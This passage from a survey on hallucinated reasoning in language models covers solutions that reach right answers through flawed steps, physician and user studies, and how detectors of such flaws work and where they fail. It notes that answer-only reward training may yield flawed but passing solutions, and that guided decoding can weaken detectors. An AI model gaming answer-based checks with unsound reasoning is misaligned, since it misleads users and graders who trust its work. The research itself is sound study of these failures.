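A second example contains no calculation errors. The task is to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$, given that $f(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$ lies between −1 and 1 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. Qwen 7B assumed that $f(0) = 1$, $f(1) = 1$ and $f(1/2) = -1$, which gives $8x^2 - 8x + 1$ and a total of 17. It checked that this polynomial meets the condition and concluded that 17 is the maximum. The check shows that 17 is possible but doesn't rule out a larger total.

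The missing argument is short. One can write the coefficients as

$$a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) - 4f(1/2), \qquad b = 4f(1/2) - 3f(0) - f(1), \qquad c = f(0)$$

Since each value of $f$ is at most 1 in size, $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most 8 and $|c|$ is at most 1, so the total can't exceed 17. Without this argument, the solution's conclusion doesn't follow from its steps, even though checking every equation would reveal no errors.

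Llama 70B produced a more extreme case on an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. Its solution had seven headed steps, with instructions such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", but no formula and no calculation. The last step announced the answer, 245, which is correct. A real solution would have found that $S_n = n\binom{2n-2}{n-1}$, where $S_n$ is the sum defined in the problem, and that

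$$\frac{S_{2022}}{S_{2021}} = \frac{2 \times 2022 \times 4041}{2021^2} = \frac{16{,}341{,}804}{4{,}084{,}441}$$

The numerator and denominator add up to 20,426,245, and the problem asks for the last three digits. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is unlikely to hit 245. The seven steps don't explain how the model got it. The model may have memorised the answer to a published problem, or it may have reached the answer in its activations without writing the steps, which the experiments on pre-committed answers suggest can happen.

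In the remaining example, the task is to find the last digit of a tower of powers. The tower should contain 24 copies of the number 24, but Qwen 7B misread the definition and used four. Both towers end in 6, because 24 raised to any even power does, so the misreading did not change the answer.

Most of the flaws the annotators found were logical errors. The Llama models made more reasoning jumps and logical errors than the Qwen models on hard problems, which raised their false-positive rate on AIME well above Qwen's. Even Qwen 1.5B had a lower rate than Llama 70B.

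### What remains after removing flawed solutions

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of candidates, once by final answer and once with the flawed solutions removed. For all four methods, both accuracies generally rose with more candidates, but a gap remained between them. They conclude that more search "does not effectively mitigate" false positives.

The false-positive rate can fall even if the gap persists. If ordinary accuracy rises from 20% to 40% while the gap stays at 5 points, the false-positive rate halves, from 25% to 12.5%, and the share of problems with a sound solution rises from 15% to 35%. The curves therefore support both the finding that search produces more sound solutions and the finding that grading with an answer key overstates how many there are.

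The comparison can't show whether scoring each step leaves fewer flaws than scoring complete solutions, because the tree searches used smaller models, easier problems and a different scorer, and any of these could change the rate.

Exact figures are available for two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models tested on AIME with best-of-256. Researchers trained one, Oat-Zero, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The other was the standard instruction-following version. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

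| Model | Right answers | Flawed among them | False-positive rate | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 27 of 90 (30.0%) | 7 | 25.9% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Standard version | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 4 | 16.0% | 21 of 90 (23.3%) |

Oat-Zero is ahead by two problems when only answers count, but behind by one when the reasoning must also be sound. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training contributed to its higher rate of flawed solutions because the reward did not depend on the steps. This fits the theory of grading described earlier, but seven flawed solutions against four is weak evidence because the difference could easily arise by chance. Wang and colleagues also expect the rate to fall where such training teaches a model to check its own work, which Oat-Zero rarely did.

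These figures also matter for training, because developers often collect solutions written by a model, keep those with the right final answer and train the next model on them. Applied to the solutions from the two models in the table, this filter would accept 52, of which 11 have flawed reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared the three sets of problems using Qwen 72B with best-of-256 and found higher rates on harder problems. They also measured the length of the solutions, presumably in tokens, though they don't state the unit.

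| Problems | Average length of all solutions | With a right answer | With a right answer and flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 572 | 537 | 876 |
| AIME | 1,117 | 973 | 1,169 |
| Omni-MATH | 880 | 702 | 1,019 |

In every set, flawed solutions were longer on average than correctly answered solutions overall. Longer solutions offer more places for a mistake, but they also tend to belong to harder problems, so the averages don't isolate the effect of length. Flawed solutions were shorter on Omni-MATH than on AIME, yet the false-positive rate was considerably higher, so length alone can't explain the difference. These averages may also be based on few flawed solutions. Lengths are whole numbers, so the unrounded MATH average of 875.75 suggests that the number of flawed solutions was a multiple of four, perhaps only four.

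### Why many samples can look better than they are

The false-positive rate was much higher for coverage, which requires only one right answer among the N solutions. On AIME, Qwen 72B had far higher coverage than best-of-N accuracy, but the gap shrank after the annotators' corrections. Many of the problems that only coverage counted as solved therefore had a right answer but no sound solution.

This can happen through guessing. A model that picked AIME answers at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, and a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Real models guess better because they can often rule out most answers. One lucky guess is enough to count as a success under coverage, but best-of-N also requires the scorer to rank it above the other 255 attempts.

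Repeated sampling's lead in coverage over guided search at 32 solutions per problem may therefore come partly from flawed solutions that reached the right answer by luck. We can't assume that luck explains the whole lead, because guided search also returned 32 solutions per problem and could have been lucky too.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* describes how an imperfect check also limits repeated sampling in programming. The check is a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and a faulty program can pass if the tests don't cover its fault. On two standard sets of programming tasks, the paper found a strong correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its rate of faulty programs that pass. It concludes that no amount of resampling can bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

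### Reasoning models and full proofs

Wang and colleagues also examined a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Its output has a thinking part and an answer part, which presents the solution to the user. The model reached the right answer on 69 of the 90 AIME problems, using a weighted vote over 64 solutions. The annotators read the answer parts and found reasoning errors in two of the 69, or 2.9%.

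The rate here, two errors in 69, is far below the small models' 16% and 26%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Many answer parts left out so much of the solution that the annotators found it hard to verify the steps. Missing steps had counted as a flaw for the other models, and counting them here would have produced a higher figure. Even without counting them, the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

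In both flawed solutions, the model reasoned correctly in the thinking part and made the error only when it explained the solution in the answer part, so the right answers were not lucky guesses. A scorer would miss the error if it read only the thinking part. Users who read only the answer part would see a right answer with a bad explanation.

*Reasoning Jury* and *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, both from 2026, also found few serious errors behind right answers. However, they used different definitions of a flaw, and *Reasoning Jury* had no human judges, so comparing their figures with those from 2025 wouldn't show how fast the rate is falling.

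Full proofs are a stricter test because they have no separate final answer to earn credit. A false-positive solution can pass an answer key and still get a low mark when graded as a proof. In the polynomial example, the solution gets full marks for its answer, 17, but fails as a proof that 17 is the maximum because it shows only that 17 can occur. Grading proofs takes more work, since people have to read every argument or translate it for a formal proof checker, and Wang and colleagues regard that translation as a significant obstacle.

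### Models looking for the same flaws

Because human annotation is expensive, Wang and colleagues tested whether models could do it instead. They assembled 453 solutions from the searches with 256 candidates and asked Llama 70B, Qwen 72B and GPT-4o whether each one was sound. They treated the human verdicts as correct.

This score is also called F1 and uses the same formula as the ProcessBench score, but it combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed solutions that the model flags).

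Suppose 20 of 100 solutions are flawed and a model flags 10 as flawed, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall 30% and its F1 score 40%.

All three models did poorly, including GPT-4o, the strongest of them. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B were at a disadvantage because they had written some of the solutions they were judging, and a model that writes an argument may also approve it when judging. All three models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

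The researchers also looked for a trace of flawed reasoning in the models' activations. They reduced activations from the last six layers to two-dimensional maps. Solutions with right answers and sound reasoning mostly lay apart from solutions with wrong answers. The false-positive solutions were scattered over both regions, slightly more often near the wrong-answer solutions. Wang and colleagues infer that false positives may be inherently hard to detect. The maps alone don't justify that inference, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a difference that a trained probe would find.

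### What physicians found

A reader can check the steps of a mathematical argument from the page, but checking medical reasoning also requires the patient's record. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians annotated model responses based on case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put clinical events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians highlighted each false passage, chose a type of hallucination and rated the risk from none to catastrophic. One response listed an irregular pulse among the emergency department's findings, which the physicians marked as inaccurate.

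Prompting for a chain of thought and adding search results to the prompt both reduced hallucinations, but neither eliminated them. In an audit, physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

In an invented example, a patient has had a rash since Sunday and started a new drug on Monday. If a model states both dates correctly and then blames the drug for the rash, its premises are true but its conclusion is impossible, because the rash came first. Looking up the drug wouldn't help, and might reinforce the error if rashes are among its listed side effects.

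The 64–72% is the share of reasoning errors among the errors that remained, so it doesn't measure how prompting affected reasoning. If the new prompts removed 30 of 50 knowledge errors and 10 of 50 reasoning errors, reasoning errors would make up 67% of the remainder even though their number had fallen by a fifth. The mix of errors also depends on the task. Putting events in order tests temporal reasoning, so an audit of that task should find many temporal errors.

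These findings suggest which errors are likely to remain once a system has better access to facts, although none of them involved guided decoding. A guide that only compared statements with a medical database would miss most of the errors in the physicians' audit. Kim and colleagues also point out that patients often lack the expertise to judge medical advice, whereas people in many other situations know enough to notice a mistake.

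### How wording affects other readers

Annotators know that they are looking for errors, while someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants to use the answer. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on consumers, separates three things that studies often confuse: whether people suspect that a response is wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. A reader of the continued fraction could suspect that 3.31758 is wrong but not check it. Another could check it, find the mistake and still rely on the answer, 3, because it is right. Ratings of a text's credibility therefore don't show how many readers noticed an error in it.

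Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

This single comparison can have more than one explanation. The table gives two invented sets of ratings, on a 1-to-7 scale, either of which would produce it.

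| System | If wording and accuracy both matter | If neither matters |
|---|---|---|
| Eloquent and correct | 6 | 5 |
| Eloquent and incorrect | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and correct | 5 | 5 |
| Curt and incorrect | 4 | 5 |

Under the first explanation, users rate the system lower for errors, but good wording makes up for it. Under the second, they notice neither the errors nor the wording. Radboud University attributes the result to fluency, which fits the first explanation. Both explanations suggest that users can't be relied on to catch hallucinated reasoning, but they call for different remedies. Plainer wording would help only in the first case.

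Clear writing doesn't always make a text more credible. When Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) compared texts by people with texts by language models, participants found the models' texts clearer and more engaging but rated both about equally for credibility, competence and trustworthiness. The result held whichever user interface displayed the text. However, the study compared human with AI authorship rather than true explanations with false ones, and it was done when fewer people had experience with chatbots.

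Other researchers have varied features that matter for reasoning. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, studied how people perceive hallucinations of different degrees and how a warning affects their perception. Degree matters because a false-positive solution may contain one wrong number among ten right ones, and a reader who would reject an absurd claim could easily miss that number. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, examined expressions of uncertainty and human-like wording, which relate more closely to stated confidence.

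These studies are more about answers and information than chains of reasoning, and readers could check the steps less carefully when the answer is right. A direct test could use the pens problem and similar ones, with solutions that all end in the right answer. Half would contain errors that cancel out. Half of the solutions in each group would use assertive wording, and the rest would use hedged wording. Readers would mark any step they thought was wrong before rating the explanation, to separate noticing an error from trusting the text. If 40% of readers noticed the errors in hedged solutions and 30% in assertive ones, it would take about 350 readers of flawed solutions for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

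## Automatic detection and measurement

People read too slowly to check every solution, so researchers have built detectors that flag hallucinated reasoning automatically. The table lists five approaches.

| Approach | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model as judge | The text of the chain, read by a language model | Mistakes that the judge would also make |
| Uncertainty across samples | Disagreement between repeated responses | A mistake that most responses share |
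| Probe on activations | The model's internal state | Mistakes unlike those in the probe's training data |
| Consistency of reasoning and answer | Whether the steps lead to the stated answer | A false premise that does lead to the answer |
| Formal or executable checking | Calculations or proofs, checked by a program | A wrong translation of the question or the explanation |

### Measuring a detector

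Researchers test detectors on reasoning chains already labeled as flawed or sound. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged chains that are flawed, and recall ($R$) is the share of flawed chains that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound chains that the detector flags.

Precision and F1 depend on how common flaws are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with correct answers had a wrong step. Out of 1,000 such solutions, the detector would flag 28 of the 35 flawed ones and about 97 sound ones, for a precision of 22% and an F1 score of 35. On the hardest olympiad set, where 51.8% of solutions with correct answers had a wrong step, the same detector would have a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 85. F1 scores from different test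 sets are therefore hard to compare.

A useless detector can also get a respectable F1 score. If half the chains are flawed, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 67%. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### A language model as judge

A judge reads the question and the whole chain, then decides whether the reasoning is sound. In *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined such a judge with a scorer that rates individual steps.

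The first experiment measured how well the correctness of answers matched the soundness of the reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved elementary word problems, and GPT-4o labelled its reasoning. Some solutions had hallucinated reasoning and a right answer, while others had sound reasoning and a wrong answer. A detector that checked only answers would misclassify both kinds. GPT-4o's labels may overstate the number of wrong answers with sound reasoning, because a judge that overlooks a mistake will label the reasoning sound. ProcessBench's human annotators found very few wrong answers with sound reasoning.

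The combined detector, ConfFuse, calculates

$$f = 0.75\,g + 0.25\,\min_j s_j$$

where $g$ is the judge's confidence in the whole chain and $s_j$ is the score of step $j$. It flags the chain if $f$ is below 0.5. Suppose a model makes a slip and later corrects it. The slip might score 0.2, but if the judge gives the whole chain 0.9, the total is 0.73 and the chain passes. A detector that used only the lowest step score would have raised a false alarm. The weights also have a drawback: once the judge's confidence exceeds two thirds, the chain passes even if a step scores zero.

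The table compares some of the detectors on two test sets.

| Detector | GSM8K and MathQA: AUROC | F1 | SVAMP: AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares samples | 0.73 | 65 | 0.76 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a step scorer | 0.88 | 77 | 0.94 | 85 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.88 | 80 | 0.95 | 88 |
| The same judge after training | 0.92 | 83 | 0.97 | 89 |
| ConfFuse with the trained judge | 0.94 | 86 | 0.98 | 90 |
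| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 0.94 | 85 | 0.97 | 88 |

Adding the step scores helped the trained judge a little. On GSM8K and MathQA, the combination performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. GPT-4o produced the hallucination labels, so these results measure agreement with GPT-4o. Performance may be lower against human labels, since GPT-4o did poorly when Wang and colleagues compared it with human annotators on harder problems.

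Writing out an analysis before the verdict made the trained judge more accurate. Its F1 score rose from 79 to 83 on GSM8K and MathQA, and from 72 to 86 on ASDiv, another set of word problems.

### Judges that reason first

Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection when a user can tolerate few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges with and without written reasoning. The judges decided whether an answer agreed with a supplied document, a narrower task than checking a chain of thought. The researchers measured accuracy at the usual threshold, then raised it until the judge flagged at most 1% of the faithful answers. The table gives both results in percent.

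| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Lynx-70B | 76.4 | 86.5 | 55.9 | 52.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |

With reasoning, all three judges were more accurate but caught fewer hallucinations at the strict threshold. Recall fell more steeply in a separate test on unsafe content, from 40.0% to 13.8%.

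Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. They stopped judges partway through their reasoning and measured the probability of each verdict. In one safety test, a user asked for a video script about making money with AI tools. The judge initially put the probability that this harmless request was unsafe at 9%. As it wrote about vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes, the probability climbed to 99%. The average probability across many false alarms also rose during reasoning, including in hallucination detection. Once mistaken verdicts have probabilities near 99%, a stricter threshold can't remove them without also removing correct ones.

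The strict threshold matters most where flaws are rare. With reasoning and the usual threshold, Lynx-8B had a recall of 82.9% and a false-alarm rate of 17.3%. If its rates were the same on the 1,000 grade-school solutions above, it would flag 29 flawed solutions and 167 sound ones. At the strict threshold, it would flag 10 sound solutions whether or not it used reasoning, along with 12 flawed ones with reasoning or 16 without it.

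The pattern has exceptions. On a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the strict threshold from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from both modes gave the best overall result for that model, with an accuracy of 86.0% and a recall of 58.0%.

A judge can also write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the safety tests, thresholds on these numbers worked much worse than thresholds on the verdict's probability. On several datasets, they caught nothing at a 1% false alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the written numbers are too coarse to set a precise threshold. If a judge writes "95" for a tenth of the sound cases and for most of the flawed ones, no cutoff can separate those cases.

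### Disagreement between samples

A detector can do without a judge of the argument by asking the model the same question several times. If the model invents an answer, it may invent a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation after grouping responses that mean the same thing, so that "62" and "62 pens are left" count as one answer:

$$H = -\sum_C p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

$p(C)$ is the share of responses in group $C$. The result is zero when all the responses agree and grows as they spread out.

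Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and nine responses agree on the same wrong answer. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If the responses instead split four, three and three, it is

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

A detector that flags values above 0.7 would miss the repeated error and flag the split, even if the group of four was right. A model with a systematic misconception also answers consistently, so agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct.

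Grouping by final answer is especially unhelpful for false-positive solutions. If ten chains all end in 62, their semantic entropy is zero, no matter how many contain errors that cancel out. Grouping by reasoning would reveal differences between the chains, but it would also treat two different sound methods as a disagreement.

### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied errors that uncertainty measures tend to miss. They call them CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". A response had to meet three conditions:

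1. The model answers the plain question correctly in six out of six attempts, five of them with random sampling.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the question comes with a harmless-looking introduction. One introduction reads like a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and another describes two students taking a test.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

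For example, a model that otherwise always names Canberra as the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" with probability 0.9 after the message about the school project.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from hallucinations. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, 10 to 40% of the hallucinations still counted as certain. These percentages cover only hallucinations on questions the model could answer, so they don't measure how often models make such errors overall.

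Any imperfect threshold misclassifies some errors, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the certain hallucinations were just noise. They compared the questions that produced them after each introduction. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia questions, 36% of the questions that produced certain hallucinations after either introduction did so after both, while random selections from the model's hallucinations overlapped by only 8%. The same questions therefore tend to cause confident errors in different settings.

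Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seemed to increase the certainty of hallucinations. After the child's message, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a certainty of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B's hallucinations had about the same certainty as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher.

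All the questions had short factual answers, so the rates may differ for chains of thought. The result still shows that a model's certainty about a claim doesn't reveal whether it can answer correctly in another context.

### How an error spreads through a chain

In a long reasoning chain, a model can return to a false claim many times before answering. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced such claims through answers about RFCs, the public documents that specify internet protocols. The RFCs provided a fixed body of facts to check against. The researchers collected 1,515 questions with five responses each. Some questions contained about three planted errors.

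| Average per chain | Correct answers | Hallucinations without planted errors | Hallucinations with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Explicit reflections on earlier claims | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

Chains that led to hallucinations contained more hedging words than correct chains, both in total and per claim. Both kinds of hallucinated chain had about 0.7 per claim, compared with about 0.5 in correct chains. Hedging might therefore help a detector that reads the whole chain, but it is less useful to someone who sees only the final answer. That answer was short for hallucinations without planted errors, and the paper describes it as overconfident.

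The models corrected or rejected 74% of the planted errors in the hallucinated chains, but introduced about five false claims of their own per chain, sometimes to support the question's mistaken premise. They both consistently rejected the errors and avoided hallucinating on only 92 of 863 questions of this kind.

Lu and colleagues describe how reflection could strengthen a false claim with the formula

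$$\Delta\text{conf} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f$ is the support from the preceding reasoning, $g$ is how well the claim fits the user's question, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Suppose the reasoning counts slightly against a claim, with $f = -0.2$, but the claim fits the question well, with $g = 0.6$. With equal weights, confidence rises by 0.2. The researchers assumed this formula to interpret the chains and didn't estimate its values from data. But in some of their cases, models did become more committed to a claim after asking themselves questions or adding unsupported assumptions.

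The researchers then edited the chains at one of three points and let the models continue. The models accepted 71.8% of the edits, but the edits reversed only 22.5% of the hallucinations. Early edits had more influence than late ones. In one case, a correction made the model drop one false claim, but other errors remained and the final answer was still wrong. Correcting one step may therefore not be enough, because a model can use the correction and still reach the old conclusion through different reasoning.

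This audit also compared seven detectors. The table shows five of them.

| Detector | F1 | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 66.8 | 0.53 | Minutes |
| Spectral entropy, calculated from internal signals | 70.5 | 0.50 | Minutes |
| HDM2, a trained detector | 21.0 | 0.45 | Minutes |
| SelfCheckGPT | 58.6 | 0.71 | Hours |
| Semantic entropy | 81.8 | 0.85 | Days |

Spectral entropy had a fairly high F1 score but ranked chains no better than chance, much like the detector that flags everything. Semantic entropy was clearly the best detector, even though some hallucinated chains had lower semantic entropy than correct ones because the model kept returning to the same false claim. But it was slow, taking up to two hours for one text of 1,014 tokens.

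### Probes and consistency checks

A probe on activations needs only one response, so it takes much less compute than sampling several. The published version of Simhi and colleagues' paper includes a mitigation based on such a probe, which worked better than existing methods on high-certainty hallucinations. This suggests that activations can contain signs of an error that the output probabilities don't show.

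What a probe detects depends on its labels. If "right" means a correct final answer, the pens chain with two cancelling errors is labelled "right", and the probe isn't trained to separate it from sound chains. A probe trained on arithmetic may also fail on medical questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes a test of whether the neurons that predict hallucination in one subject also predict it in others.

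The confidence score that USteer uses for steering can also detect errors, but it will miss those about which the model is confident.

A consistency check instead compares the reasoning with the final answer. One way is to hide the answer and ask another model which answer the reasoning implies. If the reasoning ends with "72 − 10 = 62" and the hidden answer is 26, the check flags the response. It can also catch non-entailment, as when the steps correctly place Messi in soccer and free throws in basketball but the answer is that "Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. If the steps wrongly place Messi in basketball, the same answer follows and the response passes. The pens chain with cancelling errors also passes, because its steps lead to 62.

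### Does guidance make errors harder to detect?

Guidance could hide the variation that sampling detectors rely on. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, for a semantic entropy of 1.05. If a guide multiplies the weight of B by ten, the probability of B rises to 87% after rescaling and the entropy falls to 0.47. The entropy would be the same if the guide had favoured A, so it reflects how strongly the guide favours an answer, not whether that answer is right.

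Sampling without guidance would restore the original 1.05. That value correctly signals a difficult question, but it doesn't show whether the guide chose well.

Lower entropy doesn't always make detection worse. If guidance makes right answers more uniform and leaves wrong ones scattered, the two become easier to separate. The effect has to be measured, but no published study appears to have tested hallucination detectors on the same model's chains of thought with and without guided search or activation steering.

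The closest direct evidence comes from *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025), which tested decoding methods on trivia questions, summaries, translations and code. For each method, the researchers ranked the outputs by the model's uncertainty and measured how well the ranking separated good outputs from bad ones. A score of 100 means a perfect ranking. The table gives averages for two models and two measures of uncertainty.

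| Model and decoding | Probability of the whole output | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, greedy search | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, DoLa | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, contrastive decoding | −19.1 | 15.3 |
| Zephyr 7B, greedy search | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, DoLa | 30.8 | 25.4 |

DoLa made the ranking slightly worse in three of these four comparisons, and in both comparisons with a third model, Llama-2 7B. Contrastive decoding had less predictable effects. With Llama-3, the score was negative, which means that the more probable outputs tended to be worse. With Llama-2, it improved the token-entropy ranking by roughly 10 points.

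DoLa lowered the entropy much more than it damaged the ranking. On trivia questions, Llama-3's average token entropy fell from 0.80 to 0.41. A detector with a threshold chosen for greedy search could miss many errors even if the ranking had stayed the same. Resetting the threshold would solve that part of the problem.

Chain-of-thought prompting, like guided decoding, raises accuracy and reduces uncertainty. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects detection. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a chain of thought raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 54.6% to 77.4% and lowered the entropy of its answers by 87%. However, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from token probabilities fell from 0.72 to 0.64. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

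In one example, the question was when the Earth is closest to the Sun (early January). The model's answer was "during the summer" both with and without a chain of thought. The detector gave the direct answer a high hallucination score, but gave the same answer only an average score when it came after several reasoning steps.

Part of the overall drop could be a selection effect. If a chain of thought corrects the model's low-confidence errors, the remaining errors will be high-confidence ones, even if no single error has become harder to detect. Guidance could have the same effect. This can't explain the Sun example, because the answer was wrong both times.

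Cheng and colleagues found that detection methods based on comparing samples lost the least performance, while those based on internal states or self-evaluation lost more. This ranking might not hold under guided decoding, because a guide that acts on every sample can push them all toward the same mistake.

A direct test would have a model answer the same questions with and without guidance, and people label the reasoning. Researchers could then compare each detector's AUROC between the two conditions, first on all the chains and then only on questions where the model made the same error both times. The second comparison would remove the selection effect.

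### What formal checking settles

Formal and executable checks don't depend on the model's doubt or on variation in its output, so guidance can't weaken them by reducing either. An executable check runs a calculation as a program, so it would reject "12 × 6 = 74" however confident the model was. To catch a misreading, such as subtracting the 12 boxes instead of the 10 pens, the checker also needs a correct representation of the question.

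Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to whole arguments. Someone writes the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every inference. If the proof passes, the formal claim follows from the stated assumptions and the system's basic rules, unless the checker has a fault, which is unlikely.

The formal claim may not mean the same as the original question. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. A model that translates a question about debts into natural numbers can therefore get a valid proof of a false answer. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them.

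The polynomial problem in the previous section shows how a small change in the claim can hide a gap. The task was to show that 17 is the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$, but the solution gave only one polynomial that reaches 17. These are two different formal claims:

$$\exists f:\ |a|+|b|+|c| = 17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall f:\ |a|+|b|+|c| \le 17$$

Here $f$ ranges over the polynomials that meet the problem's condition. The solution proves the claim on the left, but the answer also needs the one on the right. If the translator writes down only the left-hand claim, the checker will correctly accept the proof of that claim, even though the argument for the answer is incomplete.

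The formal proof may also differ from the explanation it is meant to check. A capable model could prove the right-hand claim by itself, which would confirm the answer, 17, even though the written explanation lacked the argument. If translation repairs or hides the flaw in 10% of flawed explanations, then the theory section's $f$, the rate at which flawed explanations pass, is at least 10% even with a perfect checker. A failed check doesn't establish that the explanation is flawed either, because the translation may be wrong instead.

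Outside mathematics, formal checking mostly tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Given the premises that Messi is a basketball player and that free throws are part of basketball, a proof assistant would accept the conclusion that he could plausibly shoot one. To reject it, the checker would need a source of facts about Messi, and would be only as reliable as that source.

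## Observations of released reasoning models

The cleanest test of guided decoding is to run the same model with and without the guide. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model such as GPT-5.2, so released models provide only indirect evidence about guidance.

Much of a reasoning model's behaviour comes from training, which usually rewards long chains of thought that end in a right answer. Such training changes the weights, so it isn't guided decoding as defined here. Still, a model trained this way often tries a step, drops it and tries another within one chain, much as a search does across many. Developers rarely disclose whether their service generates several responses and has a scorer choose one. Testers can often change the reasoning effort, but a lower setting may shorten the chain and leave a hidden selection step in place. With an open model, testers can rule out hidden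 selection by running the weights themselves, but they can't undo the training.

These models can still show whether pushing a system toward right answers, by whatever means, also makes its statements true.

### Reasoning models and their base models

Early reports from developers conflicted. DeepSeek reported that reasoning training improved its model's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in the older o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions from memory, and Qwen3-32B judged the answers.

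Some of the twelve models first learned to imitate written chains of thought and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Others had only one of these stages. The table gives accuracy in percent for nine of the models, before and after the change to reasoning.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
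| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Imitation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Imitation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
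| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

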